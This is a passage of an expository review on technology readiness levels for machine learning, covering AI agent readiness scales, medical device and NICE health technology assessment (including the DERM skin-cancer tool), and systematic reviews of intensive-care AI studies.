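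Between levels 3 and 5, the method gained two uses, inspecting brain tissue and finding defects in metal surfaces. The reviews added requirements that the tool make its results interpretable, report its uncertainty and keep an expert involved, none of which had come up in the mathematical work. The checks on data management also raised concern about a feedback loop. Pathologists might use the tool mainly for slides they found difficult, which would give the model a different mix of slides from the one it was trained on.

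In the preprint of their paper, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) show a card for version 1.0 that puts the tool at level 4. A first model maps the types of tissue on a slide, an expert selects points on the map, and a second model classifies them. The stated accuracy is above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer, at about one second per slide. The images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a change of imaging source means retraining the full model, so a hospital with a different scanner could not rely on the level 4 rating. A human expert must also take part, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases.

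The card is probably an example rather than the record of a real review. It lists Lavin as the research owner and G. Renard, his co-author on an earlier version of the levels, as the reviewer. The product owner and reviewer are "S. Wozniak / S. Jobs", presumably placeholders named after the founders of Apple.

At level 6 the medical project split, with product work continuing while researchers tried better ways of processing the data and consulted clinicians. For levels 7 to 9, the team handed the tool to a pharmaceutical company to integrate into its own software. Lavin and colleagues report no results from pathologists using the finished product, so the example covers only the preparation for use with people. The metal-inspection version did reach deployment. Its balance between missed defects and false alarms varied from site to site, and the team added this problem to its automated tests.

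### Evidence for the framework

Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven" and "industry-hardened", but their evidence consists of accounts of projects, largely their own. Besides visual inspection and the meteor cameras, they describe a recycling app, a particle-physics simulator and a system for medical diagnosis. They generated and analysed no datasets for the paper. In several passages they say what would have happened without the framework, for example that the meteor team would probably not have had such early feedback from users, but they don't compare their projects with any that did without it. They also describe no system that passed its reviews and then did serious harm, though such a case would be the most informative about how well the reviews work as a gate.

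The effort to automate meteor detection started in 2017, but Lavin and Renard published a version of the levels in 2020. It is therefore also unclear whether the team used an unpublished version from the start or some of the levels were fitted to the project afterwards.

The scale also has users outside the original group. Mayo Clinic Laboratories has published a teaching case by two Mayo physicians, EzzAddin Al Wahsh and Christopher Garcia, in which readers rate a model that predicts which patients will have a bad experience at a laboratory visit. The answer is level 4, because the model has run on real data but its team has not yet analysed the stakeholders or written product specifications. Medical researchers have also used adapted levels to grade published studies, but their definitions differ. A model tested only on past clinical data would be at level 4 in *Artificial intelligence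 in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* and probably at level 5 in *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, both from 2026.

This uptake suggests that people find the vocabulary helpful. Lavin and colleagues compare the framework to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot. Checklists can work, but each one has to be tested, and there appears to be no controlled comparison of teams that use this framework with similar teams that do not. Its effect on failures after release is therefore unknown.

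### Readiness and generality

Lavin's levels add detail about how a team should test a system. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, address a question that comes first, which is how broad a task the system is meant to perform. Their readiness-versus-generality charts plot a technology's readiness level against the breadth of its task, divided into layers. A program that translates weather bulletins might be at level 9 while a program that translates any text is still at a much lower level, so "machine translation" has no single level until someone specifies what the program must translate.

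The charts showed high levels only for narrow technologies, with general ones far behind. That judgement was about the AI of 2020, and general-purpose language models have since come into everyday use. The argument about scope still applies to them, perhaps more than to anything else. Suppose a hospital has used a language model for six months to draft discharge letters on one ward, and a doctor has corrected and signed every letter. The same model weights could then have three different readiness levels.

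| Claimed scope | Evidence | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge letters on that ward, for a doctor to sign | Six months of ordinary use, with records of corrections | 9 |
| Drafting any clinical letter in the hospital | A laboratory trial on stored records from other departments | 4 |
| Answering any question from staff or patients | Scores on general medical benchmarks | 3 |

Applying the weakest-link rule to tasks as well as parts is one way to rate a broad scope, but it seems too strict for a general assistant. There are always tasks that nobody has tested, so the rule would keep the assistant near the bottom of the scale forever, even though success on many varied tasks is some evidence about similar ones.

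The hospital could instead randomly sample the requests its staff make and have experts check the answers. If n independent requests produce no serious errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 answers without a serious error would support a rate below about 1 in 1,000. But this rate is an average across the sampled requests. If one request in 500 concerns a drug dose, the sample contains about six of them, and six answers without a serious error are compatible with an error rate as high as 39% on dose requests. The estimate also stops applying if staff start asking for different things. A broad system therefore needs separate evidence for each dangerous kind of request, which partly returns the hospital to rating narrow tasks.

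Vasquez and colleagues turn the point about scope into a rule. An assessor rates a piece of work at the breadth that its description claims, so a broad claim with narrow evidence gets the lower level that the evidence supports for the broad claim. Their nine-level scale, which merges Lavin's levels with those of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues and a set of data-readiness criteria, also imposes caps:

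level = min(L, c1, ..., c6, r).

Here L is the level that the test environment supports. Each c is a cap of 9, 6 or 4 for problems with the specification, the data (its existence, quality or legality), expert knowledge, or the algorithm. The term r is 7 for a system in a regulated field without a stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A hospital ward model with excellent results but unresolved permission to use patients' records could not score above 4.

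In one experiment, a language model used the scales to assess ten graduate theses. The theses averaged 4.7 on the original NASA scale and 6.2 on the adaptation by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, which placed six of them at level 7. One of those six had reconstructed only a single physical object with a real camera. The language model flagged the method's generality as uncertain but still assigned level 7. When a panel of separate language-model assessors used the merged scale, with ordinary program code applying the caps, the average was 4.5. The experiment covered only ten theses from one institution and had no expert ratings for comparison, so it measures how much ratings differ between scales, not how accurate they are. Still, a difference of more than one and a half levels for the same documents is large on a nine-level scale.

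The merged scale caps a rating only for problems that the description mentions. That is fair when rating a thesis summary that has no room for legal details, but it would be dangerous in a deployment gate because it would reward a team for withholding information about its data.

### Readiness and trust

In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues add a second scale, for trust. They wrote for a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which wanted to assess spacecraft that make some of their own decisions. They argue that earlier readiness levels assumed human controllers, whose values and grasp of context people largely take for granted, so giving authority to a machine requires separate grounds for trust.

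The technical scale has nine levels, each of which covers the evidence that the system performs correctly, its role and environment, its code, and its relations with operators. The trust scale also has nine:

| Trust level | Who must find the system's performance acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer, who by level 2 must also understand it |
| 3–4 | A tester, at level 4 across varied conditions that include likely causes of error |
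| 5–7 | An operator, in a simulation, then a relevant environment, then the operational environment |
| 8 | An operator, across varied conditions that include known causes of error |
| 9 | The whole community of operators |

Plotting the trust and technical scales against each other shows where people are over-confident in an immature system or under-confident in a mature one. If nurses liked the ward model in a simulated shift, its trust level might be 5 while its input-cleaning code was still at technical level 3, and the hospital would have reason to slow down.

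A high trust level cannot replace test results. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish trust, a willingness to be vulnerable, from trustworthiness, the system's actual competence. The research they review shows that the two can be only loosely connected. Overworked operators may rely on an aid they distrust, and a pilot in one study thought a single mistake would lead most pilots to switch a system off.

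Their worked example is a hypothetical neural network that docks one satellite with another. At technical level 7, the network is tested on a real satellite in orbit with a simulated partner, so the satellite cannot hit anything. At level 8, both satellites are real, and operators must approve the manoeuvre the network computes before each phase of the approach. At level 9, the network has succeeded on several programmes, and a separate monitoring system checks its safety. Unlike Lavin's levels, the example includes a stage at which people approve each action.

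The group also describes how a real system, AEGIS, gradually gained independence in selecting rocks for Mars rovers to examine. Engineers first sent it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years into the mission, and let it carry out more of the steps as their confidence grew. The Curiosity rover has used it routinely since 2016. NASA could accept the risk of the first trial partly because Opportunity had already completed its primary mission. Hospitals have no equivalent, because harm to a patient matters equally in every ward.

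The definitions need more work before anyone uses them as a gate. At level 6, the code must comply with all the standards for flight software. The level 7 definition requires only "early prototypes" of the software, in a sentence that also appears at level 3 and must have been copied by mistake. Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a starting point and ask readers to report any attempt to apply them.

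*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes adding five gates to the ordinary levels for narrow military systems: alignment with commanders' intent and the law, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system must meet a minimum standard in each, so strength in one cannot offset weakness in another. The proposal addresses a real gap, because a system can reach level 7 in a successful demonstration and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. However, its criteria are qualitative. Browne and Bailey accept that deciding whether a system is sufficiently aligned is partly a value judgement, and they leave decision-makers to judge whether, say, a 5% error rate is tolerable for a given mission.

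### Scales for language models and agents

Since 2025, several groups have proposed scales for agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan steps, operate software tools and act on the results. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) treats capability as only one component of readiness. An agent may complete its test tasks and still lack monitoring, an accountable owner or a way to undo its actions. Readiness in this sense is a property of the whole technical and organizational setup around the model, and it applies only within a defined scope of use.

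*CAGE-1* (2026) grades business agents by what they are allowed to do. A level 0 agent stays in a sandbox, isolated from real systems. At level 1 it can retrieve and summarise information, and at level 2 it can prepare actions that a person must approve. At level 3 it acts by itself within set limits, and at level 4 it runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring. Moving from level 2 to level 3 removes supervision, a change that neither NASA's levels nor Lavin's mark. But because the levels largely describe permission, an agent's level is not evidence that the permission should be granted. An organisation could make an agent "level 3" simply by switching off the approval step. *CAGE-1* recommends a formal evaluation before high-risk use at levels 3 and 4, and the case for removing supervision would have to come from that evaluation.

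*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) gives a five-level scale for factory systems that combine groups of learning agents with a language model. The levels run from testing only in simulation to formal certification for safety-critical work.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the quality of the evidence. It awards 0 to 7 stripes to one released version of an agent, much as a readiness level covers one configuration. Assessors give a score from 0 to 3 to each of 40 capabilities, such as limiting runs and protecting secrets. They separately grade the evidence for each capability, from documentation as the weakest to independent testing as the strongest. An agent can earn two stripes on documents and code, but a third requires its safety behaviours to appear in actual runs.

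The team applied the model to 30 public agents, using language models to judge each one from its code and documentation alone. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no definite level because the judges had not seen the necessary files. These results are weak evidence about the agents, because the rules made a third stripe impossible from the start and the team revised the rules after seeing its first results.

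In the repeat assessments, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same when judges saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed. An organisation that used such a scale as a gate would therefore have to decide in advance which files and test records the assessors receive. Otherwise, the developer could influence the level by choosing what to submit.

Naik and colleagues have not yet validated their levels, and they found no peer-reviewed validation of the other evidence-weighted scores for agents. The closest result in their survey is for CLEAR, a composite of cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability that Mehta proposed in 2025. CLEAR scores correlated at 0.83 with the readiness ratings of 15 people who manage deployments at companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. CLEAR therefore predicts experienced managers' opinions of an agent much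 better than accuracy does, but those opinions may not match how the agent behaves after release.

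## How medical device developers and health technology assessors use readiness

Medical device developers use versions of the technology readiness scale that depend on studies in patients and decisions by an outside regulator, while the new scales for agents rely mostly on documents and expert opinion.

### Clinical studies in place of flight tests

The US Army's medical research command has had its own definitions of technology readiness levels since at least 2003. Pentagon policy requires products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, so the command tied the upper levels to the FDA's decisions. In Britain, the University of Manchester's roadmap *Software as Medical Device* takes software developers through the same nine levels. The pivotal study in the table is the main clinical study that supports an application for approval.

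| Level | US Army, for a high-risk device | University of Manchester, for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews of the scientific literature | General methods with no specific medical use yet |
| 2 | A peer-reviewed research plan | A defined need, a draft intended use and a first economic model |
| 3 | Proof of concept in a few laboratory models | A prototype that works in the laboratory on representative health data |
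| 4 | Proof of concept and safety in laboratory or animal models | The same stage as level 3 |
| 5 | FDA review of whether a study in people can begin | Feasibility, safety and efficacy studies in a controlled care setting, then a frozen design |
| 6 | A small, closely monitored trial that shows the device is safe | The same stage as level 5 |
| 7 | Trials of safety and effectiveness with a complete prototype | A pivotal study of the final product in real care |
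| 8 | FDA approval | Regulatory approval and a full economic analysis |
| 9 | Sale, with continued surveillance | Launch, surveillance and, where appropriate, a national recommendation |

Bench tests, which measure a device by itself in a laboratory, and animal studies take the place of NASA's vacuum chamber tests, clinical studies that of test flights, and experience after sale that of the mission. Developers need permission for some of these tests. The FDA reviews the plan for a high-risk device before the first study in people, and British developers need ethical approval for pilot studies in care settings. If a study could affect patients' outcomes, they must also apply to the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

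On the Manchester roadmap, developers freeze the design before the pivotal study, so the study covers the version they intend to sell. For a machine learning system, this means locking the weights. Level 9 is more open-ended than on Mankins's scale. The Army's version has no criterion for completing it, only an instruction to continue surveillance.

Some steps up the medical scale remove more risk than others. When the Army drew up its definitions, only about one in four vaccines that entered the last phase of trials was licensed, so a vaccine that had completed level 7 would probably still fail.

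The meaning of a level also depends on the category a team chooses. The Army has separate levels for medical information technology, which do not include FDA approval. Such a system can reach level 8 by meeting its specifications in tests in the intended environment. A team would need a regulator's approval to rate the ward-alarm model at level 8 as a device, but not as information technology. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto published separate levels for devices and clinical software in 2026, and both list regulatory approval at level 8.

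Its software scale has a different weakness. Level 9 includes updating the model as needed but does not require the new version to return to an earlier level. A team could therefore replace the ward model's weights and stay at level 9, which it could not do on Lavin's scale.

The Toronto hospital uses its scale to control access to funding and support, and its development programme generally accepts projects that have completed level 3. BARDA, the US agency that funds medical products for public health emergencies, expects applicants to state a level that meets the minimum for their area. According to BARDA's *Full TechWatch Presentation Guide*, a developer can claim a level only after completing every element of that level and the levels below it. This rule settles how to rate a technology that has passed only some of its tests, one of the ambiguities that Olechowski and colleagues found.

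### Medical Device Readiness Levels

Seva, Tan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multi-dimensional readiness assessment of medical devices* that the standard technology readiness scale is inadequate for medicine because its definitions are too broad for people to agree on a level, and it leaves out device regulation, users and market competition. Human readiness levels cover users but don't require proof that a device improves patients' health.

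One objection to the readiness scale draws on an earlier review of devices meant to replace conventional colonoscopy. Five had reached level 8 or 9, but only one succeeded on the market. One of the others, the Invendoscope SC20, reached level 9 before its makers abandoned it for another design. This objection is weak because the scale was never meant to predict sales. The objection about regulation is stronger. A high-risk device cannot go from level 5 to level 6 without clinical trials, but the ordinary definitions of the levels do not mention them.

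Seva and colleagues propose nine Medical Device Readiness Levels for Class III devices, the FDA's highest-risk class. Each level from 5 up has an exit criterion. The last column of the table shows how the criteria apply to the ward-alarm model.

| Level | Exit criterion | What it could mean for the ward-alarm model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safety, before the first trial in people | If the software fails, nurses still make their usual checks |
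| 6 | Clinical effectiveness | Fewer patients collapse without warning |
| 7 | Usability | Nurses understand each warning and can respond without mistakes |
| 8 | Comfort | Carrying and answering the alarm device causes no physical strain |
| 9 | Affective response, meaning users' emotional reactions | Nurses trust the alarm, and it does not frighten patients |

The developer applies for approval after level 7, so the last two criteria concern a device already on sale. Neither is a legal requirement, but they are included because people may stop using a device that hurts or upsets them.

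This order suits an implant better than software. A heart valve can work well before anyone has perfected its instructions, but the ward model helps a patient only if a nurse notices the warning, understands it and acts. The model's clinical effectiveness at level 6 therefore depends on usability, which the team does not have to establish until level 7. Seva and colleagues put usability at level 7 to save analytical effort, although they also cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that severely burned patients, as an example of what can happen without a usability study. Testing effectiveness and usability together would be safer for a system that works by advising people.

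To check the framework, the researchers interviewed two surgeons and an engineer who had all worked on medical devices and used readiness scales. All three found it useful and agreed with the order of the criteria. They also suggested considering ethical problems at level 1, adding manufacturing readiness, and making the last two criteria optional. Three favourable opinions show that the idea is plausible to practitioners, but nobody had yet used the levels on a real project. The framework also doesn't specify which documents a team needs to complete levels 5 to 9, so assessors could disagree about these levels much as they do about the ordinary ones.

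### Risk class and legal permission

A readiness level does not give anyone legal permission to sell a device. In the Army's version of the scale, a device reaches level 8 because the FDA has approved it.

Device law sorts products by intended use and risk. In the United States, a new Class III device with no similar predecessor needs premarket approval, which the company must support with clinical trials. For many lower-risk devices, the company can instead follow the 510(k) route and show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. At level 7 on the Army's scale, a Class III device has been through trials of safety and effectiveness in patients, while a 510(k) device may have had only a test of the final prototype in a military setting.

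The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated 2022) shows how the British classes might apply to software. The framework classifies software by the role of its output and the seriousness of the patient's condition, from Class 1 (lowest risk) to Class 3 (highest).

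| Role of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs later decisions about care | 1 | 1 | 2a |
| Guides the next test or treatment, or helps to sort patients by urgency | 1 | 2a | 2b |
| Diagnoses or detects a condition for prompt action | 2a | 2b | 3 |
| Treats or prevents a condition through prompt action | 2a | 2b | 3 |

Suppose doctors read the ward model's scores only at a weekly review. The model informs later decisions, so for critically ill patients it would probably fall into Class 2a. If the same scores triggered an alarm that called for immediate action, the model would probably fall into Class 3, even though its weights, test results and arguably its readiness level would be the same. NICE presents the mapping as approximate because the class can also depend on who uses the software and how closely professionals oversee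 it.

### What health technology assessment adds

After a regulator allows a product onto the market, health technology assessment (HTA) helps a health system decide whether to use it. *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment* (Farah, Borget and colleagues, 2024) lists the nine domains of HTA's European Core Model: the health problem and how clinicians currently deal with it, the technology's technical characteristics, safety, clinical effectiveness, costs, ethics, organisational effects, effects on patients and society, and law.

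Ordinary readiness levels cover little beyond the technology itself, and the medical versions add safety and effectiveness. The comparison with current care is particularly important. If the ward model catches 80% of deteriorations but nurses already catch the same 80% with a paper chart, it has no clinical benefit, however mature it is. An assessor would also need to know how much of nurses' time the alarms take, who answers them at night, and whether the model misses more deteriorations in some patient groups than in others.

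NICE's framework turns such questions into 21 standards. Companies must describe their training data, including how well it represents the intended patients, and what they have done to prevent bias. They must define how much professional oversight the product needs, which can range from expert review of every output to periodic checks for trends. All products need an estimate of their effect on budgets, and those with high financial risk also need a full cost-effectiveness analysis. Only products in the highest of three tiers need direct evidence of effectiveness. That tier includes most regulated devices and would include the ward model. The framework is voluntary, so an NHS organisation can buy a product without applying it.

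### Assessment before the product is mature

Early health technology assessment (HTA) starts while the design can still change. If assessors wait until after the pivotal study to consider costs, the developer may discover too late that the study measured the wrong things. On the Manchester roadmap, developers review the economic literature and sketch a model of costs and benefits at level 2. They decide which data to collect at levels 3 and 4, gather preliminary figures at levels 5 and 6, add the results of the pivotal study at level 7, and complete the full analysis at level 8.

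A rough calculation shows how this can help. Suppose the ward model would cost a hospital £200,000 a year and raise 20 alarms a day, each taking 10 minutes of a nurse's time at £30 an hour. The alarms would add about £36,500 a year. If each avoided admission to intensive care saves £10,000, then

admissions to avoid ≥ (200,000 + 36,500) / 10,000 ≈ 24 a year.

With 100 alarms a day, the hospital would need to avoid about 39 admissions to break even. If it has only 30 avoidable ones, the noisier design cannot pay for itself, however well it scores in tests. The developer can learn this before building anything. A proper assessment would also count the health that patients gain, which could justify a model that loses money. But the early figures are mostly assumptions, and the people who choose them, like developers who rate their own technology, often want the project to continue.

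Some recent scales count adoption as part of readiness. On the Life Sciences Hub Wales (2025) scale, an innovation should have a full business case and a support model before level 9, the last level, which it reaches when health or social care services have adopted it. This helps people plan a product's path into the NHS. However, level 9 then partly reflects a purchasing decision, so a technically excellent product could stay at level 8 because nobody could afford it.

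### Conditional use while evidence accumulates

In its manual for the HealthTech programme, NICE (2025) sets out separate routes for early, routine and existing use. The early route, formerly called early value assessment, is for promising products that could meet a national need but lack the evidence for wide adoption. These products must already have regulatory approval, so a product can be at level 8 on the Manchester roadmap and still count as early for HTA.

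Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a product must have plausible potential to meet the need and offer value for money, and the NHS must be able to manage the risks of using it before the evidence is complete. The committee should require more confidence in the product's value if the costs would be hard to recover, for example because hospitals have to buy equipment they could not use for anything else. It can recommend that the NHS use the product while the company gathers evidence, use it only in research or with money from outside the core NHS budget, or not use it. The company should normally be able to fill the important gaps in the evidence within three years.

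Skin Analytics, a British company, went through this process with DERM, which looks for skin cancer in photographs. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, someone photographs the patient's skin with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and a fixed algorithm suggests a diagnosis. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a specialist's review. If it finds cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

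DERM had a European mark for Class III devices, the highest-risk class, and authorisation to work automatically or with a professional checking its results. NICE's committee nevertheless recommended only more research in its draft guidance. After further review, it recommended conditional use for three years.

There is a need for something like DERM. More than 650,000 people in England entered the urgent pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the 28-day standard for a diagnosis or an all-clear. According to NICE, only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. NHS England thinks DERM could discharge about 30% of cases.

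These figures also show why an assessor has to look beyond a single measure of accuracy. Suppose DERM assessed all 650,000 people, discharged 195,000 of them, and missed one cancer in 100. About 390 people with cancer would leave the urgent pathway, yet 99.8% of those discharged would not have cancer. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many cancers dermatologists would miss in the same photographs and how much harm current delays cause.

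NICE found evidence that DERM may be about as accurate as a dermatologist, whether the dermatologist works from images or sees the patient. It was unclear whether DERM would free up any specialists' time, and most of the data came from people with white skin. The recommendation therefore has several conditions:

- The company must arrange and fund the collection of evidence, and NICE checks every year that this is happening.
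- A healthcare professional must review the results of patients with black or brown skin.
- The NHS must monitor DERM's performance regularly.
- NICE may revise or withdraw the guidance if the company does not generate the evidence as planned.

NHS England also advises hospitals to consider having a professional check every result at first, and to move to autonomous use once staff are confident in how DERM works locally. The data for people with black or brown skin look similar to the rest so far, but they include so few cancers that a difference could easily go undetected. Supervision therefore varies between groups of patients according to the strength of the evidence, even though the algorithm is the same for everyone, and a single readiness level for DERM could not reflect that variation.

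The arrangement is a fairly strong gate because it has a named decision-maker, a deadline and a penalty for failing to collect evidence. But the recommendations do not set a minimum accuracy that DERM must meet for the NHS to keep using it, so after a poor result NICE would make another judgement rather than remove it automatically. In March 2026, NICE updated the evidence it wants but kept the conditional recommendation. It will decide on routine use after reviewing the three years of data.

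Other digital products have similar gaps. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, a 2026 conference abstract on NICE's assessments, found that the most common essential gap was in evidence of effectiveness (15 cases, or 56%). The evidence either lacked a comparison with standard care or had too short a follow-up.

### When the version changes after the appraisal

Farah and colleagues examined whether HTA in its current form suits AI devices. They searched medical databases and the websites of HTA agencies, and included 78 of the 775 references they found. They concluded that assessors need an adapted framework that pays more attention to data quality and integration. The obstacles they list include the opacity of some models, the difficulty of clinical validation and economic evaluation, and the speed at which AI products change. Their scoping review maps what others have written,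 so it cannot show how often these difficulties have led an agency to a wrong decision.

Updates can complicate assessment even when a model is locked. DERM's algorithm is fixed, but the company could release new versions during the three years, and NICE's recommendations name the product without a version number. If the company released one version a year and the data accumulated evenly, only a third of the evidence at the final review would concern the current version. Discarding the rest would lose most of the study's data, while pooling it all would assume that the versions perform alike. NICE's early-use rules let a committee apply data from one technology to another where appropriate, and similar reasoning could work for versions. The company could run the old and new models on the same stored photographs to show the committee how often, and for which patients, their outputs differ.

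An update can also change a product's value while making it more accurate. Suppose a new version of DERM misses fewer cancers but discharges 20% of patients instead of 30%. With 650,000 referrals a year, dermatologists would have to review another 65,000 cases. A regulator might welcome the change, or even have approved it in advance, but the original economic case for adopting DERM would no longer hold.

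A standard in NICE's framework could deal with this. Under it, the company and the evaluator should agree on a plan for measuring how a product's use and performance change over time. The plan could include the discharge rate and a limit beyond which NICE would redo the economic analysis.

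## What clinical AI scores on the scale

Few published medical AI systems have got as far as DERM. The evidence comes mainly from systematic reviews, in which a team searches for every study in a field and gives each one a readiness level. Many of these teams use a clinical version of the scale that intensive care doctors helped write, and their results depend heavily on how it defines the levels.

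### Levels for intensive care

In *Machine learning in intensive care medicine* (2020), Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues translated NASA's levels into clinical terms. A panel of three intensive care doctors and a machine learning academic revised the wording until all four agreed. After the team scored a first batch of 20 papers, the panel merged levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Clinical definition | Typical evidence |
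|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical problem identification | A literature review that defines the problem and a possible role for machine learning |
| 2 | Proposal of a model or solution | A project plan that names the dataset and the outcomes |
| 3–4 | Model prototyping and development | A model tested on records from its own hospital or a public database |
| 5 | Model validation | A test on patients from outside the original training and testing population, such as those of another hospital |
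| 6 | Real-time model testing | The model runs on live hospital data, but staff do not see its results |
| 7 | Workflow implementation | Staff see the results, and researchers assess safety, usability and effects on patients |
| 8 | Clinical outcome evaluation | A randomised trial, or a comparison of patients' outcomes before and after the model's introduction |
| 9 | Model integration | Long-term evaluation in clinical use, at several centres if appropriate |

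NASA engineers reach level 5 by testing a technology under the conditions most likely to make it fail, whereas a clinical team reaches it by testing a model on patients whose data was not used to develop it. The ward-alarm model could therefore reach level 5 on tidy records from a neighbouring hospital without being tested on readings from a loose sensor. However, the clinical definition addresses the fact that models often do worse on patients from elsewhere, which NASA's does not mention.

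At level 6, the model runs on data from a real ward, but staff take no part in the test. This matches neither of NASA's environments well, because the setting is operational but nobody responds to the warnings. Nurses first see the output at level 7, with real patients. A rehearsal with nurses in a simulated ward has no obvious place on this scale.

NASA's level 8 requires a finished system to pass its test programme. For the same level, Fleuren and colleagues ask researchers to compare patients' outcomes with those of a control group, or with outcomes before the model was introduced. This comparison tests whether the model benefits patients, which the ordinary levels don't address. But a study can reach level 8 by making the comparison even if patients did no better. It also doesn't need a regulator's approval, which the US Army's scale requires at level 8 for high-risk devices.

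The levels also apply to something different. NASA rates a tested configuration, while Fleuren and colleagues rated papers.

### Three counts of intensive care research

Fleuren and colleagues scored 172 machine learning papers, leaving out studies of children and anything from before 2008. Another group has since applied the same levels to larger collections in two reviews. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) covered studies of adults up to July 2020. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) continued the search to 10 June 2024 and found 1,263 more studies.

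| Level | Fleuren and colleagues | van de Sande and colleagues | Berkhout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | 160 (93%) | 441 (89%) | 936 (74%) |
| 5 | 8 (5%) | 35 (7%) | 302 (24%) |
| 6 | 2 (1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 (0.4%) |
| 8 | 2 (1%) | 10 (2%) | 15 (1.2%) |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All studies | 172 | 494 | 1,263 |

Testing on outside patients has become much more common. Berkhout and colleagues found it in 14% of studies from 2020 and 34% from 2024. The share of studies above level 5 has changed far less. The yearly figure rose from 1% to 3% over the same period, but the share across the whole newer collection is 2.0%, compared with 3.6% in the 2021 review. The overall share is lower because research at the lower levels grew faster, not because trials became rarer. The 2021 review found ten studies at level 8, the oldest from 1997, and the next four years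 produced another 15.

Part of the reason may be that such research is now easy to do. Of the 1,215 newer studies that developed a model, 46% used a version of MIMIC, a public database of records from one hospital in Boston. A team can build and publish a model from MIMIC without persuading hospital staff to try it.

The models that clinicians try out also serve different purposes from those that researchers mostly build. A third of the studies at level 5 or below predicted which patients would die, but none of the 25 studies above level 5 did. Thirteen of those 25 analysed images or video, compared with only 4% of the lower-level studies. A reading of a scan is perhaps easier to act on than a probability of death.

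Berkhout and colleagues found 30 studies of generative AI, all of which used language models. Sixteen were at levels 3 and 4, and 14 were at level 5. The share at level 5 is higher than in the whole collection, possibly because a hospital that tests a ready-made language model is testing it on new patients from the start. None of the 30 studies put a language model into clinical work. The search ended in mid-2024, so these figures describe an early stage of the technology.

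The 40 studies of reinforcement learning had not reached clinical work either, with 33 at levels 3 and 4 and seven at level 5. In reinforcement learning, a model learns a sequence of decisions, such as how much of a drug to give each hour, from the rewards that follow them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024) covers 36 earlier papers, 30 on prototypes or modelling and six on validation. Every paper reported that its model made better decisions than doctors, but the comparisons used only past records.

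To make such a claim, researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the model. The records show only what happened after the treatment the doctor chose. If the model recommends a dose that doctors hardly ever gave, there are few or no patients to judge it by, and the estimate depends on assumptions. The 2024 review rated all the articles at high risk of bias, mainly because of how they evaluated the models.

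Berkhout and colleagues assessed bias in 1,103 studies of conventional prediction models. They used PROBAST, a checklist that covers a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis.

| Risk of bias | Studies up to July 2020 | Studies from July 2020 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 81% | 53% |
| Unclear | 7% | 37% |
| Low | 12% | 11% |

The share of studies with a low risk of bias did not improve, although the share with a high risk fell. Almost all the change was a shift from "high" to "unclear", which means that the paper did not describe its methods well enough to judge. Only 16% of the newer studies referred to a reporting standard. Studies at level 5 did somewhat better than those below it, with 17% at low risk compared with 9%, but most still had a high or unclear risk.

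### Other fields of medicine

Reviews of other fields show a similar concentration at the lower levels. In *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, Siira, Johansson and Nygren (2025) examined 86 publications about AI that takes a patient's medical history or decides how urgently the patient needs care. They placed 76 (88%) at level 5 or below, including 50 at level 4. Six were at levels 6 to 9, and the other four received no level because they were reviews of other studies.

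A high readiness level can be a poor guide to performance, as those six studies show. The only study at level 8 examined a system that questioned outpatients and suggested diagnoses. Its accuracy was limited for complicated cases, such as older adults, and doctors did not always accept its diagnoses.

The two studies at level 9 examined systems in routine use. In one, emergency nurses worried at first that a triage aid lacked the cultural understanding the job needs, but later found that it helped them provide safe care. The other looked at who used a health system's symptom-checking chatbot and how urgent their cases were. Neither study appears to have measured whether patients fared better.

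*Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz, 2026) found nothing above level 5 in newborn care. It put roughly 28 of 46 studies at level 3, 14 at level 4 and four at level 5. All 46 relied on existing data, and none checked whether a model's performance held up from one calendar year to another. Most of these models predict deaths, and models with that aim had not gone beyond level 5 in adult intensive care either. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz did not use PubMed, the main index of medical research, as a primary source, and they accept that they may have missed some clinical validation studies as a result.

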